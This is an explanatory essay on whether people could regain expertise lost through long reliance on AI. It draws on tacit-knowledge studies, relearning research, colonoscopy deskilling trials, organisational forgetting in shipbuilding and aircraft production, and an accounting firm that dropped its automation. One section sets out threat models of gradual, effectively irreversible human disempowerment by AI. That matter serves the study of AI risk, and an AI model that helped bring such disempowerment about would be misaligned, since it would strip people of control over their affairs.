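# Could people recover expertise lost through long reliance on AI?

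## What is lost when people stop doing skilled work, and what would recovery mean?

Expertise is the ability to do difficult work well, and people keep it mostly by doing the work. When a machine takes over a task, a person or workforce that used to do it can lose the skill through disuse, which is called deskilling. Newcomers may never learn the skill because a tool did the work from the start, which is called never-skilling. Worry about both is older than modern AI. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and grasp of the situation decline, so that the operator is least ready to step in when it matters most. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf.

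Bainbridge was concerned with the operator at the moment automation fails. The problem is different if people let AI systems do skilled work for decades and then want to do it themselves again. Recoverability concerns whether they could regain the lost ability, which of them could, how much time and other resources it would take, and what standard they could reach.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

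If people stopped doing skilled work, they could lose tacit knowledge, the know-how that they hold in their practice and judgment and have not fully written down, and perhaps cannot. The idea comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. Explicit knowledge is what someone has set down in words, drawings, formulas or files, which others can store and copy without its author. It would still exist in textbooks, patents, engineering drawings and source code.

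*The TEA Set*, by the sociologist Harry Collins (1974), is a well-known demonstration that the unwritten part of a skill matters. It traces how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members. He later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories involved in passing the technique to Britain. The laser suited his study because success was easy to recognise, since it either produced a beam or didn't, and because building one was a modest project. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

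Several people he spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had succeeded. Every laboratory except the originator learned through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff with a laboratory that already had a working laser. Go-betweens didn't help, and respondents twice described failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser. Even contact with someone who had built one didn't guarantee success, and laboratories often failed after one visit and had to go back.

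In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gives an example of what the diagrams left out. A builder working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from there to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance (opposition to a rapid change in current) would be too high for the laser to work. Someone who had seen a working model would build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

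Documents could also make the work seem to need more precision than it did. One source laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One recipient found this impossible. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

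The study is good evidence that documents failed in this network, but much weaker evidence that they must fail. Many early articles were published to claim priority. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is always enough to show that you have done it, but never enough for anyone else to do it. In the 2021 interview, Collins remembers the journals as having very good information, which is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 1974. A later article gave details down to manufacturers' part numbers. When Collins wrote, an American laboratory had just begun building from it, though its staff started by telephoning the people who wrote it. Collins also allows for reinvention, in which people gain or regain an ability through new research and trial and error, without a living practitioner to learn from. He notes that a British and a French laboratory were at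 most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version of the laser. He also says that the case was probably unusually suited to his thesis, since the field was new and experimental.

But another difference would make recovery harder. Everyone in the study was already a physicist and had an equipped laboratory and access to a successful builder. A society that had left laser physics to machines for two generations would have none of these.

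*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes another case in which a lack of contact held people up. The quantity measured, Q, is higher the more slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal stops ringing. From about 1980 a group at Moscow State University reported values up to 400 million, while other laboratories, including Caltech, Stanford and Glasgow, could not get past about 50 million. In 1998 a Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow and then hosted a Russian colleague for a week, but still failed. He returned in the summer of 1999, and after another week of long days in the laboratory they measured more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present. After a delay of some twenty years, success had taken about a year from the first visit, including a few weeks of shared work. Collins attributes only part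 of the delay to missing tacit knowledge, since the Cold War had also kept the groups apart and left some Western physicists doubting the Russian figures. He lists nuclear weapons development among the other fields where tacit knowledge has mattered.

He also separates five kinds of knowledge that a visit can pass on, some of which would survive the death of the last practitioner much better than others. The first is merely concealed, because people keep tricks of the trade to themselves or journals have no room for them. The second goes unsaid because the teacher doesn't realise what the learner needs to hear, and the learner doesn't know what to ask. The third has to be conveyed by pointing or touch. The fourth consists of habits whose importance nobody has noticed. The fifth is like a speaker's grasp of grammar, which people use without knowing how they do it.

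A careful organisation could record its concealed tricks before its experts retired. Later science may explain a habit that nobody had noticed, and someone who never met the experts could then learn it from a written description. Skills like speaking a native language pass only through apprenticeship, so a break in the chain of apprentices would damage them most. Collins says a difficult procedure can also become routine when someone packages it in "turnkey" equipment, so that its users no longer need the tacit knowledge. AI systems that do skilled work fit this description fairly well, and relying on them is fine as long as they work.

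People rebuilding a lost skill would have one advantage over its inventors, because they would know it could be done. A physicist told Collins that lining up a helium–neon laser takes so much patience that nobody could believe it would work unless they already knew it would.

### Individuals, organisations and networks

Expertise sits in more than one place, and a loss in one of them is not the same problem as a loss in all.

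The most familiar loss is of an individual's skill, such as a doctor's ability to read a scan or a programmer's ability to find a fault. People who once had the skill have a fairly good chance of recovering it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, treats deskilling as in principle the most straightforward to remedy of the harms it discusses, because the remedy is to bring back the practice that AI displaced. Deskilling is also the easiest of these harms to see, since assessments that used to show competence begin to show decline. But people who never learned the skill have no earlier practice to restore. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that researchers acquire unwritten expertise by doing research, so a world that handed research tasks wholesale to AI would eventually stop producing experts. The generation that missed this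 training would need teachers, who might have retired by then.

Organisations hold a different sort of knowledge, such as who to ask about what, which check catches which error, and why a procedure contains a step that looks pointless. *AI Debris* (2026) uses the term "capability debris" for the human judgment and expertise that an organisation loses by adopting AI. Managers often expect this ability to return once they remove the system, but they may find too few skilled staff, missing tacit knowledge and employees who have lost confidence in their own decisions. The damage can stay hidden for years. According to *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026), a firm that reduces its experienced staff may maintain its output while losing its capacity to recover when something breaks. Both claims are plausible, but showing how often this happens and how severe it is would take cases of organisations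 that lost a system.

Expertise also depends on the networks around organisations: suppliers, schools, professional bodies and competitors who hire each other's staff. The industrial part of these networks is called the industrial commons. It consists of the suppliers, skilled workers, tools and shared know-how that many firms in a region or country draw on, and it is easy to overlook while it works. The TEA laser was cheap partly because any laser laboratory already owned oscilloscopes and detectors, and because universities kept training people who could use them. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's later book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, reports a stronger view, that an important form of tacit knowledge belongs to society and individuals feed on it like parasites. If that is right, a country could keep a few dozen experts on retainer and still lose much of what made them expert.

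### Three strengths of recovery, and the time limit

Recovering expertise can mean several things. Most literally, it means that people relearn the lost technique and get the same result with it, as the Glasgow physicists did with sapphire.

Often nobody needs that much. People need the function, and they may get it by substitution, which means using a different technique in place of the lost one. The banister rail is a small example, since that laboratory had a working laser without the precise machining. Substitution makes many losses look less serious, but somebody has to acquire the new technique's own tacit knowledge, and the technique may cost more or work less well.

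The hardest demand is recovery at the scale a society needs. One surgical team that can operate without AI assistance proves that the skill exists, but a health service needs thousands of dependable teams, along with people to train them and firms to supply them. One of Collins's respondents said that big lasers worked perhaps one day in five, which physicists can tolerate but hospitals can't. People arguing about recoverability easily confuse these meanings. A country may be unable to do everywhere what has been demonstrated once, and a technique may be lost permanently without leaving anybody worse off.

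People once worked out everything they now know how to do, so given enough generations they could presumably work out almost all of it again. But recovery comes in time only if *R*, the time people need to rebuild an ability to the required standard and scale, is shorter than *E*, the time they can endure without it. *E* depends on the ability. A city cannot go twenty days without clean water, but physicists lacked a good measurement of sapphire for twenty years, and this only inconvenienced one branch of their field.

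*E* depends heavily on why people want the work back. If the AI systems keep running reliably, people can relearn at their own pace, and *E* may be decades. If the systems have failed, or people are afraid to keep using them, *E* shrinks to however long people can manage on stocks, backups and improvised methods.

### The argument that the loss could be permanent

This bears on AI risk because some researchers expect people to lose control of their affairs gradually and permanently. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even incremental progress in AI could cause an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, without a sudden takeover. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI systems fill those roles, these institutions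 need people less, and people lose leverage over them. The process ends in disempowerment, which the paper defines as being unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, a profession can start to decline before any machine can do its work, through what they call anticipatory disinvestment. Once firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to spend years learning or teaching it, and they put the money into AI instead. That makes the takeover more likely and more necessary.

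In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) worries that humanity could be "progressively enfeebled" as machines take over the management of civilisation. He cites E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops" as a picture of that future. He suggests that well-designed machines might withhold help so that people have to exert themselves, but that people may find this tiring and choose systems that are a little more helpful than is good for them. In an interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he adds that scientific curiosity is not natural to human beings and emerged over thousands of years of culture. If so, people could not count on it to reappear when they needed it.

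Neither of these is quite an argument from lost know-how. Kulveit and colleagues derive permanence mainly from lost influence, and Russell is writing about an age of superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. An argument from lost expertise needs neither assumption. It goes like this:

1. Long reliance on AI systems destroys the expertise that people would need to do the work themselves.
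2. The loss goes deep enough that people could no longer run the things they depend on.
3. Rebuilding the expertise would take longer, or cost more, than people could bear.
4. Therefore disempowerment could last, even without superintelligent AI.

People could remain permanently dependent on quite ordinary AI systems because they could not get through the period between giving up the systems and being able to cope without them. This would not require an opponent, whereas most accounts of a permanent loss of control involve a more capable one that stops people from taking power back.

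The premises are not equally well supported. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites studies that report skill atrophy and reduced vigilance, and it warns that users may never build the foundations for expertise. This evidence does not show that reliance destroys expertise. The claim about depth requires losses in organisations and networks as well as in individuals, because a country whose practitioners are out of practice can still recover if its schools and suppliers work.

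The most important claim is that rebuilding lost expertise would take too long or cost too much, and writers on AI who discuss it at all have mostly just asserted it. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the human mind, describes a potentially permanent "Sovereignty Trap", in which the costs of reclaiming independent judgment become prohibitive. But it blames unstructured delegation rather than the use of AI as such, which implies that people could avoid the trap. Others go further and claim that societies will be unable to disentangle themselves from AI at all. *AI as Teammate* takes the opposite view, that restored practice is a straightforward cure, at least for skills that people once had. Past attempts to rebuild lost abilities are a better guide than any of these statements, because they show how long rebuilding took and how much it cost.

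When we ask whether people could recover expertise, we assume that they want the work back and that nobody will stop them from taking it, so that only knowledge is missing. Kulveit and colleagues would reject this assumption. They expect firms and states that insist on human labour and close human oversight to lose out to rivals that don't, and they doubt that people would keep enough power to change this. Most of their argument would therefore hold even with evidence that people can regain lost skills. Evidence of permanent loss would be a problem even for people who think Kulveit and colleagues are wrong about politics and economics, since votes and money don't help much if nobody can learn the work in time.

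## How fast do individual skills fade, and do they return with practice?

If practice can restore a lost skill, the effect should be visible when people try to relearn it. Psychologists have been able to measure this since the 1880s by timing how long someone takes to learn something, waiting, and then timing how long they take to learn it again.

### Savings in relearning

The method comes from the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who experimented on himself. He memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and then memorised the same lists again. Savings in relearning is the time he saved on the second attempt, as a share of the time he had needed on the first. If *L* is the time for the first learning and *R* is the time for relearning, then

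savings = (*L* − *R*) / *L*

Someone who takes 20 minutes to learn a list and 12 minutes to relearn it a month later has saved 8 of the 20 minutes, or 40%. Measuring this saving detects learning that an ordinary memory test would miss, because people may recall nothing of an old list and still relearn it faster than they would learn a new one.

Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, had one subject spend 70 hours learning lists and relearning them after intervals of between 20 minutes and 31 days. The results were similar to Ebbinghaus's, although the curve was probably not quite smooth and seemed to jump upwards at one day. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, proved that savings, the effort saved when relearning, does not depend on how strongly the person first encoded the material.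 Recall tests lack this property, so people who learned something badly should appear to forget it more slowly at first, which makes it hard to compare them with people who learned it well.

Rearranging the formula gives *R* = *L* × (1 − savings), where *R* is the time one person needs to rebuild an ability. Savings of 40% would cut a ten-year training to six years, which is still a long time to wait for a surgeon. This example only illustrates the arithmetic. Ebbinghaus and his successors measured memory for lists over a month at most, so their percentages may not apply to a profession after decades.

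### Which skills fade fastest

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 data points from 53 articles about people who had stopped using a skill or body of knowledge after training. The average loss was almost zero immediately after training (0.01 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread) but large after more than a year without use (1.4 standard deviations). If scores follow a bell curve, the larger loss puts the average person at about the 8th percentile of freshly trained people.

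People retained skill better on physical tasks than on cognitive ones, and better on tasks that reward speed than on tasks that reward accuracy. They also retained skill better on natural tasks, the kind people meet outside a laboratory, than on artificial ones. Much of the work people hand to AI systems combines features that speed the loss of skill with features that slow it. Reading a scan, for example, is cognitive and depends on accuracy, which should make the skill fade quickly, but it is also a natural task, which should slow the loss.

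These results are a poor guide to what happens over decades, because the band "more than a year" groups someone who stopped thirteen months ago with someone who stopped ten years ago. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger meta-analysis with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, criticises earlier reviews for relying on a modest number of studies, mostly with short gaps. It treats the length of the gap as a continuous variable rather than in bands. But it covers procedural skills with a motor component, so it is less relevant to diagnosis or legal judgment.

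Airline pilots have had longer than almost anyone to lose skills to automation. The pattern in Arthur and colleagues' data suggests that pilots' hand-flying should hold up better than the thinking that goes with it, such as keeping track of where the aircraft is and what has to happen next. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), which fits a mathematical model of skill loss to published results, cites Casner and Schooler's finding that 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness after prolonged use of autopilots. This is consistent with the prediction, but it doesn't show a decline unless we know how many pilots would have failed before they relied on autopilots.

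### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the system was on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

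If this was a loss of skill, it was remarkably fast. The doctors were still doing unaided colonoscopies, only about a fifth fewer than before, so this wasn't disuse in the ordinary sense. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people used to AI support become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies when using AI. A doctor who has stopped looking carefully still knows how to, and should be able to start again much sooner than one who has forgotten how.

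But AI may not have caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the extra workload might be responsible. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, so the two groups of patients came to the clinics under different circumstances. Adjusting for differences such as age and sex hardly changed the result, and the odds of finding an adenoma were about 30% lower after AI arrived. But the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients, so the adjustment could not remove every difference between the groups. The study also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

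The results also show signs of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, and Budzyń and colleagues raise this explanation themselves. The pattern looks similar when doctors are grouped by sex. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men.

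Critics also object, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), that the study's secondary results are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, because neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy is weak support for this objection. It fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The detection of advanced adenomas is stronger support, since it was practically unchanged. This may be because advanced adenomas tend to be larger, so even an inattentive doctor sees them.

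*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), offers a more favorable interpretation called skill reallocation. Doctors who can leave spotting growths to a reliable tool may focus on exposing the whole bowel lining or judging what kind of growth they are looking at. This may be sensible while the tool works, but it doesn't help when doctors have to work without it. The published reply from Budzyń and two colleagues describes their study as a way to generate hypotheses. It also cites aviation research in which excessive automation diminished pilots' manual skills.

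The claim that clinicians lose skill after exposure to AI depends heavily on the Polish study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence for it.

A later Norwegian trial came closer to testing whether skills recover. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies per phase, and the analysis covers 5,013. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) measuring 5 millimetres or more.

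| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI, but after Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's unaided performance differed significantly before and after using it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This is consistent with a modest lasting loss, but one as large as the loss in Poland, where the corresponding figure was 0.69, would be surprising, although the two studies counted different growths.

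Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right, because deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. This is plausible, particularly if the problem is attention. But nobody measured how the Norwegian doctors performed without AI during the AI phase, so we don't know whether their unaided skill fell and recovered or never fell.

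The trial has other weaknesses. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase, and all seven were still gaining experience, which could have hidden a loss. Between the first and last phases, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. The trial is still decent evidence that experienced doctors can use AI for some months and then stop without much harm to their skills, but doctors who had relied on it for twenty years might not do as well.

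### Learning with the answer to hand

Randomised experiments give cleaner evidence of cause and effect, but over much shorter periods. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people in the United States fraction problems to solve. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, with the solutions already in its prompt, while the control group worked alone. After twelve problems the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to do unaided. The AI group solved 57% of these and the control group 74%. The AI group also skipped more of them (20% against 11%), although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

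In this first experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. For a second experiment, they recruited 667 people and screened everyone beforehand on problems without AI. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

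How people used the AI seemed to matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, and these participants solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so some of this difference may come from other differences between the people in each group, even though the groups had scored similarly on the pretest.

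People don't forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes. The control group had just practised on a series of problems, and many people in the AI group had not, so the experiment mainly measures missed practice and perhaps less willingness to struggle. Those losses may be easy to make up after one session, but they matter more if the same thing happens in every session.

Studies of pupils and students cover somewhat longer periods. Liu and colleagues summarise a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which school pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to tutor them did less harm. According to *The enrichment paradox*, pupils using the version without safeguards scored 17% lower on unaided exams after four 90-minute sessions. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Barcaui that found lasting harm to undergraduates' performance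 after AI-assisted coursework.

The same thing can happen to adults who already have a profession. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a randomised trial by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had learned, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors, the ability they would need most to check or replace the AI's work. The trial was small and tested what the engineers had learned from one task, which probably left their existing programming skills untouched.

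Newer experiments support the idea that people's later skill depends on how much effort they keep making themselves. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with a simulated assistant. Those who asked for help did worse after it was removed, and people asked for more help when it was cheaper. But later skill was more closely related to how much independent reasoning people had kept doing than to how often they had asked for help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), which tests feedback that prompts people to think about how they are using an assistant, likewise argues that deskilling depends on how people use AI. It notes that assistants that withhold direct answers can prevent losses, but that earlier work had not shown that they leave people better off than having no AI.

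### Recovery after the AI is gone

To find out whether people recover, researchers would have to measure unaided skill before people use AI, show that this skill falls while they rely on AI, withdraw the AI, and then test them repeatedly as they practise. A search found no studies that had done this. The Norwegian trial did not measure unaided skill while people were relying on AI, and the Polish one ended while the doctors were still using it.

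Research that seems more relevant doesn't help answer this question. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed between 21 and 36 students and staff at a time over six months, with no control group, and they acknowledge that six months is too short to show whether any change reverses. AI researchers have barely begun to study deskilling. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on the subject.

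So the case for recovery rests mostly on older research on relearning, which gives good reason to expect that a doctor or programmer would regain a skill faster than they first acquired it. That research doesn't establish how much faster they would regain it after twenty years, or whether they would get back to their old standard. *AI as Teammate* treats restored practice as the remedy, and it may well be, but nobody seems to have tested it on people who had come to depend on AI.

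### People who never learned

Someone who never learned a skill has no savings, so *R* equals *L* in the formula. A beginner would need all ten years of a training program that a lapsed specialist with 40% savings could redo in six. The beginner also needs more teaching, because the lapsed specialist can remember some of what a teacher would explain.

Beginners are also poor judges of what they lack. *AI as Teammate* cites a study of 157 first-year medical students working with simulated patients, in which between 95% and 98% overestimated how well they had done. A lapsed expert can at least compare their work with a memory of doing it competently. The same paper also describes mis-skilling, in which people acquire a flawed skill that looks like real learning. In one experiment it cites, medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students who saw none,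 and their confidence no longer tracked whether they were right. People who have been mis-skilled may have to unlearn the flawed skill before they can start learning the correct one.

Researchers do not yet know whether training with AI leaves doctors unable to work alone. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and finds that AI helps these doctors detect more adenomas. It identifies the effect on their later performance without AI as the priority for future research. AI did not seem to harm the skills of the less experienced doctors in Norway, but each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, so they had already learned the basics without AI.

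Over decades, a workforce can lose a skill even if no individual forgets it, because the people who learned it retire and are replaced by people who never learned it. Suppose that careers last 40 years, that people retire at a steady rate, and that newcomers learn only to work with AI. After 20 years, half the workforce will never have done the job without AI, and the other half will be the workers closest to retirement. After 40 years, nobody still working will have earlier skills to recover.

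## How do organisations forget, and what happens when they must do without the software?

Organisational forgetting is the decline of a firm's or programme's accumulated production experience when output stops or staff leave, as when a workforce loses a skill because its experienced members retire. Economists have studied it mainly in factories, where they can count the labour hours spent on each ship or aircraft. A company that needs more hours than it used to for the same product may have lost some of what it knew.

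### The standard model

In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that aircraft makers needed less labour for each plane as they built more of them. Engineers came to expect labour per plane to fall by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. This model assumes that experience keeps its full value, so a plane built twenty years ago counts as much as one built last month. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple changed the model so that experience could lose value over time.

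Let *X* be a company's experience, *q* the number of units it makes in a month, and *r* the share of its experience that it retains from one month to the next. Then

*X* next month = *r* × *X* this month + *q*

and the hours of labour per unit, *H*, are

*H* = *A* × *X*⁻ᵇ

where *A* is a constant and *b* measures how steeply labour falls as experience grows. If each doubling of experience cuts labour by 20%, *b* is about 0.32.

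Suppose a company that retains 96% of its experience each month stops production. After a year it would have 0.96¹², or 61%, of its old experience, and with *b* at 0.32, each unit would take about 1.2 times as much labour as before. After five years it would have only 9% of its old experience, but each unit would take only about 2.2 times as much labour.

By the same formula, if the company had been producing steadily before the gap and restarts at its old rate, the shortfall in its experience halves about every 17 months. So 17 months after restarting from a five-year gap, it would have 54% of its old experience and need about 1.2 times as much labour as before the gap.

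These figures are encouraging partly because they rest on the model's assumption that a company with hardly any experience can always make another unit if it spends enough hours on it. Under that assumption, losing experience can add many hours to the work but can't make it impossible. Restarting at the old rate also takes a factory, suppliers and enough workers to cover the extra hours. Economists fitted the model to production lines that slowed down and sped up, so applying it to a gap of many years is a guess.

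### How much do shipyards and aircraft makers forget?

Argote, Beckman and Epple studied the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War, and found rapid forgetting. A summary by the complexity researcher César Hidalgo, quoted in the blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, gives the rate as 15% to 25% a month. At those rates, a yard that stopped work would have 3% to 14% of its experience left after a year.

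Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used the original records in the National Archives and found a much lower rate of forgetting, which "may well be zero". Hidalgo puts Thompson's estimate at 3% to 6% a month. The richer records let Thompson account for changes in the mix of ships. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar ship needs more hours even if nobody has forgotten anything, and those extra hours will look like forgetting in a study that doesn't account for the switch.

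How much the shipyards learned is also in doubt. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, examined Calship, one of the largest yards, and found that output per worker rose as capital equipment increased and quality fell. He measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop serious fractures that threatened its crew. If more equipment and lower quality explain much of the gain, the yards had learned less from experience and so had less to forget.

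The best evidence for forgetting comes from Lockheed's production of the L-1011, a wide-body jet that it built between 1970 and 1984. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* used the company's records of the labour that went into each plane. Output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, which makes forgetting easier to detect, because steady production masks it with simultaneous learning. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. After that, the hours per plane rose, which shouldn't happen if experience only accumulates.

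Benkard's preferred estimate is that Lockheed retained 96% of its experience each month. The worked example above uses this rate, but he also found a steeper learning curve than the usual 20%, with *b* at 0.63. On a steeper curve, losing the same share of experience raises labour per plane more. Using both of his estimates, a one-year gap would raise it to about 1.4 times its old level and a five-year gap to about 4.7 times.

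| Estimate | Loss per month | Experience left after 1 year | Experience left after 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, shipyards | 15–25% | 3–14% | almost none |
| Thompson, shipyards, in Hidalgo's summary | 3–6% | 48–69% | 2–16% |
| Benkard, L-1011 | 4% | 61% | 9% |

Benkard tested several other explanations for the rising hours. There was a strike at the end of 1977, but production was already very low then, and labour per plane peaked again more than two years later. A stronger alternative is that hours rose because Lockheed began building a second type of L-1011, with a shorter fuselage, in 1978. A model with no forgetting, but with a lasting labour penalty once the company was building both types, fits the data almost as well overall. Benkard rejects it because it misses the early rise in hours and doesn't account for the new type taking more and more labour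 for about two years while output was growing. That is a fairly good reason, though the evidence comes from a single programme.

Only about 70% of what Lockheed had learned on one type of plane carried over to the other, so the first plane of the new type took roughly 25% more labour than another of the old type would have. People who take work back after decades will rarely want to make exactly what their predecessors made, so even perfectly preserved experience would only partly apply.

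Lockheed may have lost expertise without any worker forgetting how to build aircraft. Benkard notes this possibility, and his data cannot separate people forgetting from people leaving. Lockheed laid off workers when orders fell and often could not get the same people back. The union contract also let senior employees move into better jobs as these opened up, and one vacancy could shift as many as ten people into jobs for which they needed training. In the shipyards, by contrast, Argote, Beckman and Epple found that hiring and firing made no significant difference to productivity.

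The cause of forgetting matters more to recovery than the rate. A company that has lost people may be able to rehire them in the first few years after they leave, and one whose staff are out of practice can expect them to relearn faster than they first learned. Benkard also suspects that firms have some control over the rate, for example by keeping workers on when there is too little work.

When software takes over a task, the loss of expertise can stay hidden because the firm continues to deliver. But *q* in the formula would have to count only the output people produce themselves, which drops towards zero.

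### The accounting firm that switched off its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm where this happened. AccComp, as the paper calls it, is a Finnish company with nearly 1,000 employees that does other companies' accounts. Part of the job is tracking fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, as they lose value. A company's accounts and its tax return follow different rules, and if nobody reconciles the two each year, the mismatch grows and becomes very hard to trace. The regulations give little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly by doing the work.

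In 2008 AccComp bought a program that did nearly all of this. The program followed fixed rules, according to Rinta-Kahila in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, so it wasn't AI in the current sense. It calculated the depreciation, filled in a copy of the tax form and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, and it almost never made a mistake.

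The software could also explain its calculations, and the vendor offered training, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. One remembered tuning out in training sessions because changes in the law were already "thought out behind the software". Another copied the program's answers straight into her replies to the tax office. Everybody was legally responsible for the reports, though few could have produced them themselves. The firm had put one employee in charge of keeping everyone's knowledge up to date, but it didn't require the others to attend outside training and never tested them.

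In 2015 managers replaced the program with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's software. They didn't realise how much the old program did, and the accountants couldn't tell them. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the same firm, found that staff had asked for features in the new system without knowing which ones they needed. The managers left out a function they regarded as a luxury, which allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax figures. The employee who had been responsible for everyone's knowledge disliked the decision and soon left.

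For some months nothing seemed wrong. Then the tax office and clients began asking why balance sheets didn't match, and the accountants discovered that nobody had been making the allocations. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. AccComp had to hire consultants from the old program's vendor, who traced the errors and produced correct tax reports. An accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

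The accountants asked for the automation back, but managers thought accountants ought to have the skill themselves, so the accountants relearned it. They looked up old cases in an offline copy of the program and copied its forms into spreadsheets to work out how it had reached its results. They read its manual and the tax law, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the rules. The firm ran workshops on example cases and sent staff on courses at the chamber of commerce, this time making attendance compulsory. It also had them write manuals for the next person.

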